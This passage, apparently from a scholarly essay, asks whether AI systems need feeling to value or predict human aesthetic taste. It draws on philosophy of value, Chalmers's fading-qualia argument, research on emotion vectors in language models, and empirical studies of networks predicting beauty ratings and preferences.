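The first and last conditions concern beliefs and decisions, which are fairly easy to describe by their roles. The middle two mention emotion and experience, but they can also be read functionally. Disappointment has typical causes, such as losing something one was looking forward to, and typical effects, such as an opera-goer thinking repeatedly about a cancelled performance and looking for another date. A system with a state like this would meet the second condition whether or not the state felt like anything. It would meet the third if it let the state guide it and did not try to correct the state as a fault. Kubala remarks that Scheffler says little about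 what experiencing an emotion as appropriate involves, which leaves room for this reading. Still, "experience" ordinarily means felt experience, and if the word is read that way, the same four conditions make feeling necessary for valuing.

Even on that reading, the conditions are about valuing, not accuracy, and Kubala's examples show that someone can judge a thing valuable without valuing it, or the reverse. He quotes Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's observation that someone can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without the emotional investment that valuing them would take. For the reverse case he invents Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European Cup, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players and gets frustrated when Spain scores in the final, but he still says that following football is not a worthy pursuit.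 Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing it valuable, and that Scheffler's first condition is therefore not necessary for valuing.

If Kubala is right, a system that gives correct verdicts on pictures meets at most the one condition that is not necessary for valuing. He also notes that people can value only a limited number of things but can, in principle, judge any number of things valuable. When CropReward picked the best crops of half a million photographs, it was doing something much more like judging them valuable than valuing them.

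Kubala suggests finding out whether Rafael values football or only the buzz of the tournament by watching what he does after the tournament ends. The same test would suit a machine. If developers reward a system for protecting pictures and then stop, an observer who doesn't know whether the system feels anything can still see whether it keeps protecting them or drops them at once.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021) explains the definition's two technical terms in *What Would Lewis Do?*. To value something is to desire to desire it. A man who finds Wagner tedious but wishes he wanted to hear more of him values Wagner in this sense, and a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes doesn't value smoking. The ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which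 a person imagines the thing fully before taking an attitude to it.

A desire to desire is easy to define by what it does, without requiring any feeling. According to Nolan, Lewis explains action by the beliefs and desires that produce it. A desire to desire would then be a state that leads a system to change its own motives, as when a man buys a season ticket in the hope of coming to like Wagner.

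Imaginative acquaintance is a weaker demand than the acquaintance principle, since imagined contact with the work is enough, but it is harder to treat in the same way. To imagine a slow movement fully, a person would presumably have to imagine how it feels to hear it, and a system with no felt experience could not do that. The functional alternative is a complete representation of the music and its effects that can engage the system's desires. Engaging those desires matters as much as the representation. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, describes the standard method for finding out what has basic value as getting clear about what the object is like and seeing whether you respond to it with emotion and motivation. This method relies on the person's own response, so a system that represented every note but had no responses, felt or functional, could not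 use it.

A system with no felt experience could still learn about value from us. Lewis says that his theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology, and an outsider can learn those facts. A system that could not imagine a piece of music at all might learn which music people want to want once they know it well. But its evidence would have to come from people in something like the ideal conditions Lewis describes, and a rater who glances at two images and clicks on one is far from those conditions.

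### How much of the role is enough

Anyone who holds the functional view has to say what the role is. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (Campero, 2024) collects proposals about valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of experience, and finds four recurring functional components. Valence motivates directly. It makes different experiences comparable, so an animal will put up with one bad state to avoid a worse one. It is directed partly at itself, as when people take painkillers to end the pain even though the injury remains. It also comes with a sense that the experience is one's own.

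A person absorbed in a painting shows all four components. They stay in front of it, skip lunch for it, want the experience to continue and not just the painting to exist, and regard the enjoyment as their own. CropReward has at most a version of the second component, since its single numerical score makes all crops of a photograph comparable.

Campero also lists thirteen more specific indicators. In one of them, a "liking" critic assigns value and a "wanting" actor updates its behaviour accordingly. An image generator trained by reinforcement learning against a preference score already fits that loose description, with the score as the critic and the generator as the actor. Few people would say that such a pair enjoys pictures, even in a purely functional sense, because the score has none of the other connections that liking has in a person, such as those to memory, boredom, curiosity and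 plans. Campero says that the indicators vary in their level of detail, and that their sources don't always make clear whether they are necessary, sufficient or just important. Filling a role that a simple training loop can fill is not enough to count as valuing, and it isn't obvious how much more is needed.

### The duplicate argument

One way around the problem is to copy a person's entire functional organisation. Suppose engineers replace each of an art critic's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) specifies a system's functional organisation by its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules for how those states depend on inputs and earlier states and how outputs depend on those states. Two systems are functional duplicates if they share this organisation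 in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do, and if they are in corresponding states at the time. For brains, he thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

The critic's duplicate gives the same verdicts as the critic by definition. It praises the same pictures and hesitates over the same ones, and if she would come to like an unfamiliar style on her third visit, so would the duplicate. If the duplicate could lack feeling, then tracking taste as well as she does does not require feeling. If it could not lack feeling, then anything that functions exactly as the critic does must also feel.

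Chalmers argues that the laws of nature rule out a system that works like a human brain but feels nothing, though he grants that the idea is intelligible and may even be logically possible. Opponents have tried to make his view look absurd by imagining strange duplicates of the brain, such as Ned Block's population of China organised to work like one, or John Searle's system of water pipes. Chalmers replies that a hundred billion neurons do produce experience, which seems just as strange.

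Chalmers's positive argument starts by assuming the opposite of what he wants to prove. He supposes that a silicon duplicate of himself, called Robot, feels nothing, and he imagines a long series of systems between the two, each with one more neuron replaced. Chalmers is at a basketball game, seeing bright red and yellow uniforms. Since Robot experiences nothing, that experience must either vanish all at once or fade somewhere along the series.

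If experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would wipe out a whole field of it, which would require a sudden jump in the laws of nature unlike any we know of. If it faded, a system partway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see only a tepid pink. But because Joe is also a functional duplicate, he would exclaim about the bright red uniforms and complain about noise he barely hears. He would be conscious, rational and free of any functional fault, yet wrong about everything he experiences and unable to find out. Chalmers thinks this is very implausible and concludes that Robot would have had experiences after all. He offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

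A half-converted critic would be in Joe's position. She would write that the reds were vivid and that she left the gallery shaken, when she had seen pale pink and felt almost nothing. Her mistake about her feelings is perhaps less bizarre than her mistake about the color, since people do misjudge how moved they are. But they can usually notice this later, whereas she would never be able to.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes an alternative to both fading and sudden disappearance. Suppose an experience is identical to a pattern of activity across a whole brain, as water is identical to liquid H2O. As chips replace more neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as *brain* activity, because "brain" has no sharp boundary. In the middle of the series, there is no fact of the matter about whether Joe has the original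 vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. He never sees pale pink, so he is never systematically wrong about his experience, and no single replacement switches it off. By the end, the system definitely feels nothing. This works only if consciousness has vague boundaries and depends on brain-wide patterns, and Mogensen accepts that both assumptions are controversial. He also reports Block's more direct objection that there is something wrong with Joe, because his introspection is failing completely. Finally, he points out that Chalmers's principle describes only what silicon duplicates would experience if they could exist, and some philosophers doubt that they could.

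This dispute bears on whether the duplicate feels, but not on whether it tracks, because it tracks by definition. For the same reason, the argument supports few conclusions about actual systems. The duplicate keeps everything that feeling *does* in the critic, including whatever makes her look again, grow bored or change her mind. It might lack only how these states feel. So the argument shows at most that tracking doesn't need the felt quality in addition to the role feeling plays. CropReward has neither, and it agrees with its raters only about three times in four. A perfect replica of a bird would fly, but nobody could infer from this that a machine without wings would. People learned that balloons fly by building them, and whether a system without feeling or its role can track reliably must likewise be tested.

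A defender of the feeling view can therefore accept the duplicate argument and still hold that an accurate system would need something that plays the role of feeling. We also can't use Chalmers's principle to determine whether a system organised quite differently from a brain has experiences. For systems that are not duplicates, it makes more sense to look for internal states that play part of that role.

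### Emotion representations in language models

The most detailed attempt to do this is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Anthropic, studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character experiencing that emotion. For each emotion, they recorded the model's internal activations (the numbers its layers pass on) as it processed the stories, averaged them, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text. This left one direction in the model's internal space for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

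The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. When the researchers changed only the number of milligrams in a user's message about having taken Tylenol for back pain, the activations changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

The experiment closest to valuing measured the model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two in every pair, in both orders. From the 4,032 answers they computed an Elo score, similar to a Bradley-Terry score, for each activity. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score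 lower (−0.74).

To test whether the vectors influenced the model's choices, the researchers then steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points means the model would pick the activity about 77% of the time in an otherwise even choice. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlations (r = 0.85).

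Other models contain similar structures. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the main dimension along which emotion vectors differ correlates with how pleasant the emotion is, at up to 0.76 and 0.83 respectively. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour in every model tried, the smallest of which had 124 million parameters. Hardly anyone would attribute feelings to a language model that small, so the vectors are poor evidence of felt experience. Sofroniew and colleagues speak of "functional emotions" and say that these do not imply any subjective experience.

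There are reasons to be cautious about treating the vectors as evidence of valuing. The researchers built them from stories about characters, and found that a vector tracks whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whoever has it. They found no sign of a lasting emotional state of the assistant's own, although the model can track one indirectly by looking back at earlier parts of a conversation. They also say that the same method could extract concepts such as hunger or soreness, and a "hunger" vector would not make a model hungry. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) describes steering that changes the emotion a model perceives in a text while preserving what the text says, which fits well with the model representing other people's emotions.

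The steering result can be understood in two ways. Adding the "blissful" vector to the description of a dull task may make the model favour that task, or it may make the model mistake the task for a blissful one, which anyone would choose.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the Anthropic team's findings do not show even functional emotion. Their standard requires a system to interpret situations in context and reorganise its processing in response, but it does not require conscious feeling or a body. When a person is frightened, for example, their attention narrows, they make decisions faster, and they remember threatening things more readily, and these changes last as long as the episode does. The Anthropic team measured the model's output, not changes of this kind.

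Goldenberg and Gross also object that human emotions have no consistent signature in the brain, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of a word's meaning than like fear. This objection is weaker than their point about reorganisation, because averaging over 1,200 stories would yield a single vector even if the individual cases differed greatly. But they go too far when they say that no such reorganisation happens in the model. They are right that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, but how much weight the model gives to each earlier word depends on its current activations, so an emotion vector could in principle narrow what the model attends to. Someone would have to measure whether it does. Goldenberg and Gross would be persuaded by sustained changes in attention, in processing speed, and in the type and likelihood of responses. They think a group of frightened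 people can already meet this standard as a group, so they have no objection in principle to a machine that does.

For aesthetic valuing, the equivalent evidence would be a model that returned to a picture it had favoured, gave up something else to keep it available, and went on doing so in new conversations. The preference experiment asked for stated choices about tasks. It did not cover artworks or test whether preferences persisted. The research does establish that language models represent emotions in a form that affects their choices, which is useful for predicting how people will respond to a story or a song.

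### Learning taste from those who feel

Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the vectors to the way a language model learns to predict text. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so representing which one is writing helps the model predict the text. The central idea of the learned-prediction view is the same: people's feelings produce regular patterns in what they say and choose, and a system can learn those patterns without having the feelings.

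Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defends a general version of this view. He defines values broadly, as systematic preferences, and traces them to the fact that living things must keep themselves going or die. Evolution has given them internal stand-ins for natural selection. For example, an animal spits out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter, before the poison can kill it. Language models, he argues, have nothing comparable at stake. They produce outputs for people and take their goals from prompts. But they pick up human values along with everything else they learn from text.

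He also gives a reason why a system would have to learn people's values. Someone buying a household object cares about its price, safety, elegance, reliability and much else, but could neither list every criterion nor say exactly how much each one counts. The buyer uses many of these criteria without being aware of it. Nobody can program such values explicitly, and Birkhoff's formula for beauty failed for roughly this reason. But a system may be able to learn them from examples.

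Heylighen also concludes that language models feel nothing, on the grounds that feeling requires a vulnerable body. This claim is contested, but the learned-prediction view does not depend on it. The view requires only that any feelings the system may have do not affect its verdicts.

The roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi and colleagues have proposed the collective world model hypothesis, which could explain how text carries so much about experiences the system has never had. On their account, people see, touch and hear the world through their bodies, and must settle on words that let them coordinate. Over time, their language comes to encode a model of the world that no single speaker built. A language model trained on that language approximates the collective model, and so gets the results of embodied experience secondhand.

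Applied to taste, the hypothesis would explain how a system could use words like "haunting" or "cloying" correctly. Enough people have felt a chill at certain melodies, and said so, that the word "haunting" is now associated with slow tempos, minor keys, solitary voices and particular recordings. A system can learn these associations without ever feeling a chill. The hypothesis also suggests that the system should fail on reactions that nobody describes, or that everyone describes differently, because these leave it little to learn from. Preference models partly avoid this problem because they learn from choices, and a person can choose one picture over another without being able to say why.

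The main objection to the learned-prediction view is that such a system needs a continuing supply of human responses. For example, everything Rafael said about football until June 2008 was dismissive, so a model trained on his record would have predicted that he would skip the final. He found out that he had changed when he got frustrated that Spain had scored, and only new responses from him could have corrected the model's prediction.

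The difficulty applies more generally to Heylighen's stand-ins, which work while the world resembles the one that shaped them. Bitterness stands in for poison, so an animal will also spit out a harmless fruit that happens to be bitter. A preference score similarly stands in for people's reactions and lets a developer discard a picture before anyone has had to dislike it, but a score fitted to last year's choices will still give low ratings to a style that people have since come to love. The system may also degrade its own evidence. If people see only pictures that a model has selected, their choices show which of those they prefer, but not whether they would have preferred one it rejected. And if machine-written reviews fill the text that later models learn from, those models will learn from predictions of responses instead of actual responses.

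A model does need fresh data, but it can still be accurate, just as weather forecasters can be accurate while needing new readings every day. A human critic who wants to know what other people will like also has to find out from them. Her only advantage is that she has one extra response, her own, available at once. That response is a weak guide, since the designers whom Zhu and colleagues studied matched the majority of their fellow panellists not much more often than chance. A model could probably learn more about other people's tastes from a few hundred of their fresh responses than the critic could from her own feeling. The objection is strongest when there are no other responses yet, as with the first works in a new style, because the critic's own response is then better than no guide at all.

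Functional counterparts of liking would help the system track human taste only if they changed as people's responses change. People tire of a style after enough of it, and some then start to enjoy what they used to find ugly. A state tuned to reproduce this year's taste won't change in this way unless the system also has a functional counterpart of boredom. The critic's duplicate would have one, but present preference models have nothing like it.

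### Where the three views part

None of these views is a numerical theory, and each needs added assumptions to yield predictions. The feeling view has implications for accuracy only if matching people's verdicts is assumed to require felt understanding. On the functional view, accuracy should depend on how much of the human role a system reproduces. On the learned-prediction view, it should depend on the quantity and quality of the human responses the system has learned from, regardless of how the system works internally.

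Average ratings are the weakest test of the views, because even Sibley's insensitive man was often right and averaging removes many of the personal reactions that would be hardest to predict. Taste that people can't put into words is a better test. If feeling reveals what descriptions leave out, an unfeeling system should predict this kind of taste poorly. But if people's choices contain the missing information, a model trained on them should do much better than one limited to stated criteria.

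*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) draws on an experiment in which more than 500 people rated pictures for beauty and reported sensations in different parts of the body. Pictures that people found more beautiful also produced more sensation in the upper abdomen, and no other body part showed a significant link. Few people are likely to have written about this link, so a system that learns from text should tend to miss it. On the learned-prediction view, missing it need not make the system's beauty ratings any worse.

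| | Feeling view (with the premise about matching) | Functional view | Learned-prediction view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratings | Partial success, with a gap that more data does not close | Success to the extent that the system's states respond to works as human liking does | Success close to the ceiling, given enough ratings |
| Unstated taste | Poor results, even after training on choices | Good results if the system has a working counterpart of liking, whether or not it can state its criteria | Good results from training on choices, worse from stated criteria alone |
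| Bodily response | No real match, and worse verdicts wherever the body contributes | A match only if something in the system does the body's work | A match where people describe their sensations; elsewhere a mismatch that costs little accuracy |
| New styles | A sharp drop in accuracy compared with people who can feel | Accuracy holds up if the system's responses shift as people's do | A drop in accuracy, then recovery once new human responses arrive |

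## How well models predict what people on average find beautiful or moving

The feeling view implies that a system without feeling will fall short at predicting average ratings however much data it learns from, while the learned-prediction view implies that the shortfall will shrink with more data.

### Networks that only process images

Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested 180 image-processing networks that other researchers had trained for tasks such as naming the object in a photograph, not for predicting feelings. They used two existing collections of human ratings. The first, OASIS, contains 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. For these, 822 people had rated how positive or negative (valence) and how stirred up or calm (arousal) each picture made them feel, and another 751 had rated beauty. The second collection, from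 the psychologist Edward Vessel and colleagues, contains artworks, faces, landscapes and buildings, rated only for beauty.

As a network processes a picture, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Conwell and colleagues left the networks unchanged and looked for a weighted sum of those numbers, called a linear readout, that came close to people's average rating. They chose the weights using 899 of the 900 OASIS photographs, predicted the rating of the remaining one, and repeated this for each photograph. For the average object-recognition network, predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.75 for beauty, 0.69 for arousal and 0.66 for valence. In Vessel's collection, the correlation for beauty was 0.67.

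To see what these correlations are worth, suppose that a hundred people rate a set of pictures and a second hundred then rate the same set. The two panels' averages won't match exactly, because each depends partly on who happened to take part. If they correlate at 0.9, one panel's averages account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in the other's. A model whose predictions correlate with the first panel's averages at 0.6 accounts for 0.6², or 36%. Conwell and colleagues would divide 36 by 81 and credit the model with 44% of the explainable variance:

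explainable variance explained = (correlation of predictions with ratings)² / (correlation between panels)²

They estimated the correlation between panels of raters by splitting the raters in half 10,000 times and correcting for the smaller size of the halves. For beauty in OASIS it was 0.989, so the average network's correlation of 0.746 amounts to 57% of the explainable variance. The figure was 51% for arousal, 45% for valence and 61% for beauty in Vessel's collection, for an average of 53.5%. The best network trained without captions reached 72.9%. *Affectless Visual Machines Explain a Majority of Variance in Human Visual Affect* (Graham, Conwell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference version, reported 53% for the average network and 72% for the best.

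The formula slightly overstates how well models do, because it gives 100% to a model that matches a second panel of the same size, and that panel has random variation of its own. In the example, a perfect predictor of the whole population's average would correlate with the first panel at √0.9, or about 0.95, and would score 111%. Relative to that predictor, the model with a correlation of 0.6 explains 40% rather than 44%. The difference hardly matters for OASIS, where about a hundred people rated each photograph for beauty. In Vessel's collection, where the correlation between panels was 0.86, the stricter standard lowers the average network's share from 61% to about 52%.

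Conwell and colleagues also compared the networks with individual raters. For beauty in OASIS, the average network's predictions were closer to the group average than 74% of the respondents' own ratings were. The share was 78% for arousal but only 17% for valence. In Vessel's collection, the network's predictions were closer than every respondent's ratings. These comparisons favor the networks because the readout was fitted to the group average, while the respondents were giving their own opinions and not trying to guess it.

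Accuracy varied widely with the kind of picture. In Vessel's collection, predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.88 for faces and 0.45 for art. People also disagree more about art. One person's ratings correlated with everyone else's average at 0.58 for landscapes and 0.28 for art. Much of the difference in accuracy therefore probably comes from disagreement among raters, not from art being especially hard for a machine.

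### What the readout supplies

The readout's weights come from people's ratings, so human feelings enter the system at that step. Before it, the network does not rate beauty. If someone reversed the sign of every readout weight, the same network would rank the ugliest pictures highest. The study shows that what a network computes to recognise objects contains a great deal of information about how pictures make people feel, but it does not show that the network has taste.

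Even an untrained network can respond to differences in facial beauty. Petrova (2026), in *Researchers find AI spontaneously develops a sense of facial beauty without training*, describes how Tianxin Shu, Delong Zhang and colleagues showed computer-generated faces, graded by beauty, to a network with random connections. Some of its units responded selectively to particular levels of beauty, and a simple sorting algorithm that the researchers trained on those units could identify the more attractive of two faces. Calling this "a sense of facial beauty" is misleading, because nothing matters to a random network and it took a trained algorithm to turn its responses into choices.

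The faces in that experiment were also highly standardised, with little variation in lighting, hair or background. On the more varied photographs that Conwell and colleagues used, training mattered a great deal. They compared 72 trained networks with untrained copies, and no untrained copy did better than its trained counterpart on any kind of rating. The best predictions usually came from the deepest layers, which represent things like objects and scenes, not just edges and colours. Networks that learned from unlabelled pictures predicted the ratings just as well as those that learned from pictures whose objects people had labelled.

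A readout that predicts the beauty of one set of pictures extremely well may not work on other pictures. When Conwell and colleagues fitted a readout to the landscapes in one collection and tested it on those in the other, the correlation was about 0.46. A readout fitted to Vessel's faces was nearly useless on the OASIS photographs, with an average correlation of 0.06.

Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a system can't match people's average verdicts without felt understanding. These networks have no body, no emotional training and no way to describe an inner life in conversation, yet a weighted sum of their outputs predicted more than half of what was predictable. Someone who thinks feeling is necessary could still point to the 27% that the best network missed.

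### Adding language

Other networks explained some of that 27%. CLIP, a family of networks from OpenAI, learned by matching 400 million pictures with their captions. The best CLIP network explained 87% of the explainable variance across the two collections. For Vessel's artworks, it explained 92%, compared with 62% for the best object-recognition network. Both estimates for the artworks are very uncertain because people agree so little about art, and the range for CLIP was 64% to 120%.

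CLIP's lead might come from language, from training on far more pictures, or from captions that mention feelings, such as "a beautiful sunset". Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, tried to separate the first two explanations using the OASIS beauty ratings. They compared networks with the same design, trained on the same 15 million pictures. Replacing picture-only training with caption training made no clear difference, but combining the two added about seven percentage points. Language therefore seems to help a little. The size and variety of CLIP's training data probably explain much of the rest of its lead, since the best picture-only network, trained on about a billion pictures, reached 74.6%.

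In the same follow-up, Conwell and colleagues tested how much of the information can be put into words. They had a language model caption each photograph from CLIP's representation of it, then predicted the photograph's beauty from the caption alone. The captions accounted for 38.6% of the explainable variance, and just counting the words in them accounted for about half of that. Better captions and a better language model raised the figure to about 60%, while a CLIP network using the photographs themselves reached 83%. Machine-written captions are short and sometimes wrong, so a good description might convey more than these did.

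The shortfall thus fell from 27% to 13%, though nobody would say the changes to the networks gave them feelings. We would expect this on the learned-prediction view, especially if captions that express people's feelings contributed to the drop. Nobody has shown what the remaining 13% consists of.

### Asking a model what viewers will feel

A readout needs hundreds of human ratings before it can predict anything. Vision-language models, which take pictures as input and answer in words, can make predictions without being given any ratings. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of these models, without example ratings, on 1,676 pictures from three collections that psychologists use to evoke emotions.

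In one task, a model had to name the emotion that people had rated highest for each picture. Nowicki and colleagues scored the answers with a weighted F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Two of the collections had six emotions, and the best model scored 84% on one and 69% on the other. Happiness was the right answer for 54% of the pictures in that second collection, but a model that always answered "happiness" would have scored only 38%. On a collection of AI-generated pictures with twelve emotions, the best score was 75%. The models did worst on anger and surprise, though those scores are based on few pictures; in one collection, only seven had anger as their top emotion.

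In another task, the researchers asked the stronger models how much of each emotion a picture would evoke in an average person. The answers correlated with people's average ratings at 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the collection of pictures. The models predicted pleasantness well, with correlations above 0.84, but their correlations for arousal were only 0.44 to 0.52. They also tended to overestimate the strength of people's reactions.

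Like the vision-language models, the networks in the 2025 study had no bodies, but their readouts predicted arousal, the most bodily of these ratings, slightly better than valence. The comparison is rough because the pictures and methods were different, but it suggests that lacking a body doesn't explain the vision-language models' weakness on arousal. It also suggests that pictures contain the information and that these models don't use it well when they answer. One possible reason is that people write about whether a picture is lovely or horrible much more often than about how stirred up it made them.

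### From the average person to a particular one

Predicting one person's ratings is much harder than predicting the average. When Nowicki and colleagues gave models a rater's age, sex, country and mood, the effect on accuracy was small and inconsistent. This is not very surprising, since people of the same age, sex and country may have very different taste in pictures. A record of the person's past ratings should be more useful.

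Conwell and colleagues had individual ratings from the people who rated OASIS, about 225 pictures each. They fitted a separate readout to each person's ratings. For beauty, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.43 and ranged from slightly below zero to 0.67 across people. People whose taste was close to the group's were easier to predict, even though everyone had rated about the same number of pictures.

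This falls short of the second grade of success, which requires a model to predict a person's ratings better than the population average does. A typical respondent's beauty ratings correlated with everyone else's average at well over 0.6, so a photograph's average rating would have predicted a respondent's rating more accurately than that respondent's personal readout did. For a photograph nobody had rated, a readout fitted to the whole group would probably also have done at least as well as the personal one.

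Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, found a similar pattern with paintings. Five people had rated 239 abstract and 238 representational paintings, most of the latter landscapes, for beauty and for how much they liked them. The researchers fed the output of an object-recognition network into a second, smaller network, which they trained on 140 paintings and tested on 99 others. It predicted the five raters' average as follows, compared with a simpler model that used eleven measured features such as brightness, symmetry and the density of edges:

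| Rating | Correlation, eleven features | Correlation, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, abstract | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Liking, abstract | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Beauty, representational | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Liking, representational | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The network most improved predictions of how beautiful people found abstract paintings, which have no obvious subject to recognise. Features learned from photographs of objects evidently capture something about colour and composition that the eleven measurements miss. The network barely improved predictions of how much people liked the same paintings, which fits the distinction between judging a work and preferring it.

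Bethi and colleagues' network predicted individual raters' scores significantly less well than the average score, whether they trained it on the rater's own scores or on the other four people's. They think the likely reasons are noise in the ratings and too little data for each person. But personal taste could produce the same result, and their experiment can't separate the three. Researchers would have to ask people to rate the same paintings twice to find out how much of the error comes from inconsistent ratings. More data per person would also help, and comparisons may be a faster way to collect it. In a small trial with five people, choosing between two paintings took about 11 seconds per item, and giving a rating took about 27.

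Present results therefore show only that a couple of hundred ratings, analyzed with a general-purpose vision network, are not enough to learn an individual's taste well, not that a system without feelings can't learn it. A human friend would face some of the same difficulty, and would probably have seen the person react to far more than 225 pictures.

### The right order with the wrong scores

*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and Mendiratta, 2026) compared how 2,513 people and four models (Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok) rated the attractiveness of faces. All of the models' ratings correlated strongly with people's, so they ranked the faces in much the same order. But the models gave higher scores and used a narrower range.

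These errors matter for some purposes and not for others. Suppose people give three faces 3, 5 and 7, and a model gives them 6, 7 and 8. The model ranks the faces correctly, so it would always pick the one people prefer. A developer could also recover the human scores by doubling the model's and subtracting nine. But the person with the first face would think they were above the middle of the scale when other people put them well below it.

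A single correction works only if the model inflates every score in the same way. Grandas and colleagues found that only age predicted how attractive both people and models rated a face, while the patterns for ethnicity and gender varied between models. The models may therefore rank faces in a similar order to people but use different cues, and they could be less accurate for some groups of faces than we would expect from the overall correlation.

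All three researchers work for Qoves, which *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini overrate facial attractiveness compared to human judges* (Dolan, 2026) describes as a personal beauty consultancy. Qoves sells its own assessments of faces, so it has an interest in finding fault with the free ones chatbots give. Its finding that chatbots rank faces well does not serve that interest, and there is support for it outside the company. *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the psychologist Robin Kramer of the University of Lincoln also found that ChatGPT's evaluations of faces generally agreed with people's.

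### When buyers pay for what they like

Ratings cost nothing, so people may not give them much thought. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people spend money instead. They ran three experiments with 1,025 participants in total. In the first, 296 people each designed three computer games by sending three rounds of messages to an AI coding agent, starting from a plain game similar to Tetris or Pong. They could play the game between rounds to see what needed changing. For comparison, the language model Sonnet 4.6 wrote a single message asking the same agent to redesign the same plain game, and could not play the result.

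The participants then played other people's games and the AI's, and stated how much they would pay to play each one for at least another minute instead of the plain version. The payment rule gave them a reason to answer honestly. In the first experiment, they offered an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for those people had designed.

In the second experiment, 180 professionals from creative industries, 51 of them from the games industry, designed games. In the third, 549 new buyers chose among the professionals' games, the amateurs' and the AI's. The professionals' games got higher quality ratings than the amateurs', but buyers still offered 0.16 standard deviations less for them than for the AI's. The buyers also rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people's games beat the AI's even at the top of the range.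 Conlon (2026), in *Production with and by AI*, registered the first experiment before it began and added the plans for the other two in August, while the project was under way.

Knowing who had designed a game made no detectable difference. Buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had made them and 6.0 cents more when they did. Being told who made a work may affect how people rate it more than how they act. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by either a human or an AI. People who thought an AI had written it rated it lower, but they spent as much time reading it and were willing to pay just as much to finish it. A preference model would therefore learn a bias against AI writing if it were trained on the ratings, but not if it were trained on what people were willing to pay.

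The results of the games experiment are hard to explain if feeling gives a designer a practical advantage. The human designers could feel whether their games were fun, and in the first experiment they came from the same population as the buyers, so their own enjoyment should have been a good guide. The AI could not play any games. It is less clear that it had no feelings, since Sonnet 4.6 is a large language model and not a simple vision network.

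The experiment also measures more than taste. The AI's single message averaged 235 words, against a total of 89 per game for the professionals and 60 for the amateurs, so the AI may have won by suggesting more improvements rather than by better judging which ones people would enjoy. The designers' predictions fit this explanation. Before seeing the AI's work, the amateurs expected their games to fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and the professionals expected 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. They could recognise a better idea, which suggests that they lacked ideas rather than taste.

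## Whether models can learn the part of taste that people cannot put into words

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of their taste people cannot put into words, in fields from fiction to software. It opens with a quotation from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1910 that mathematical beauty is almost impossible to state and is "felt rather than formulated".

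If the feeling view is right, a model without feeling should do no better at judging this part of taste than Sibley's insensitive man, who had only generalisations to go on. If the learned-prediction view is right, the model should learn some of this part of taste from people's choices, even if nobody can say what it has learned.

### Three ways to predict the same choices

Spangher and colleagues gathered 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had already made of them, such as upvotes, prizes, editors' selections and paper acceptances. About 16 million of the judgements are individually recorded decisions, and the rest are totals of votes and clicks. The team used this material to build 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour.

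The study compared three kinds of predictor. The first uses only checks that a program can carry out, such as running code or measuring how a story's paragraphs are arranged. The second adds criteria stated in words, which a language model applies to the text. For stories, these include whether the prose reads aloud smoothly and whether small tensions make the reader want to continue. The third, a version of the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.1-8B, is trained directly on the texts and outcomes and is given no criteria. The articulability gap is the amount by which the third predictor outperforms the second.

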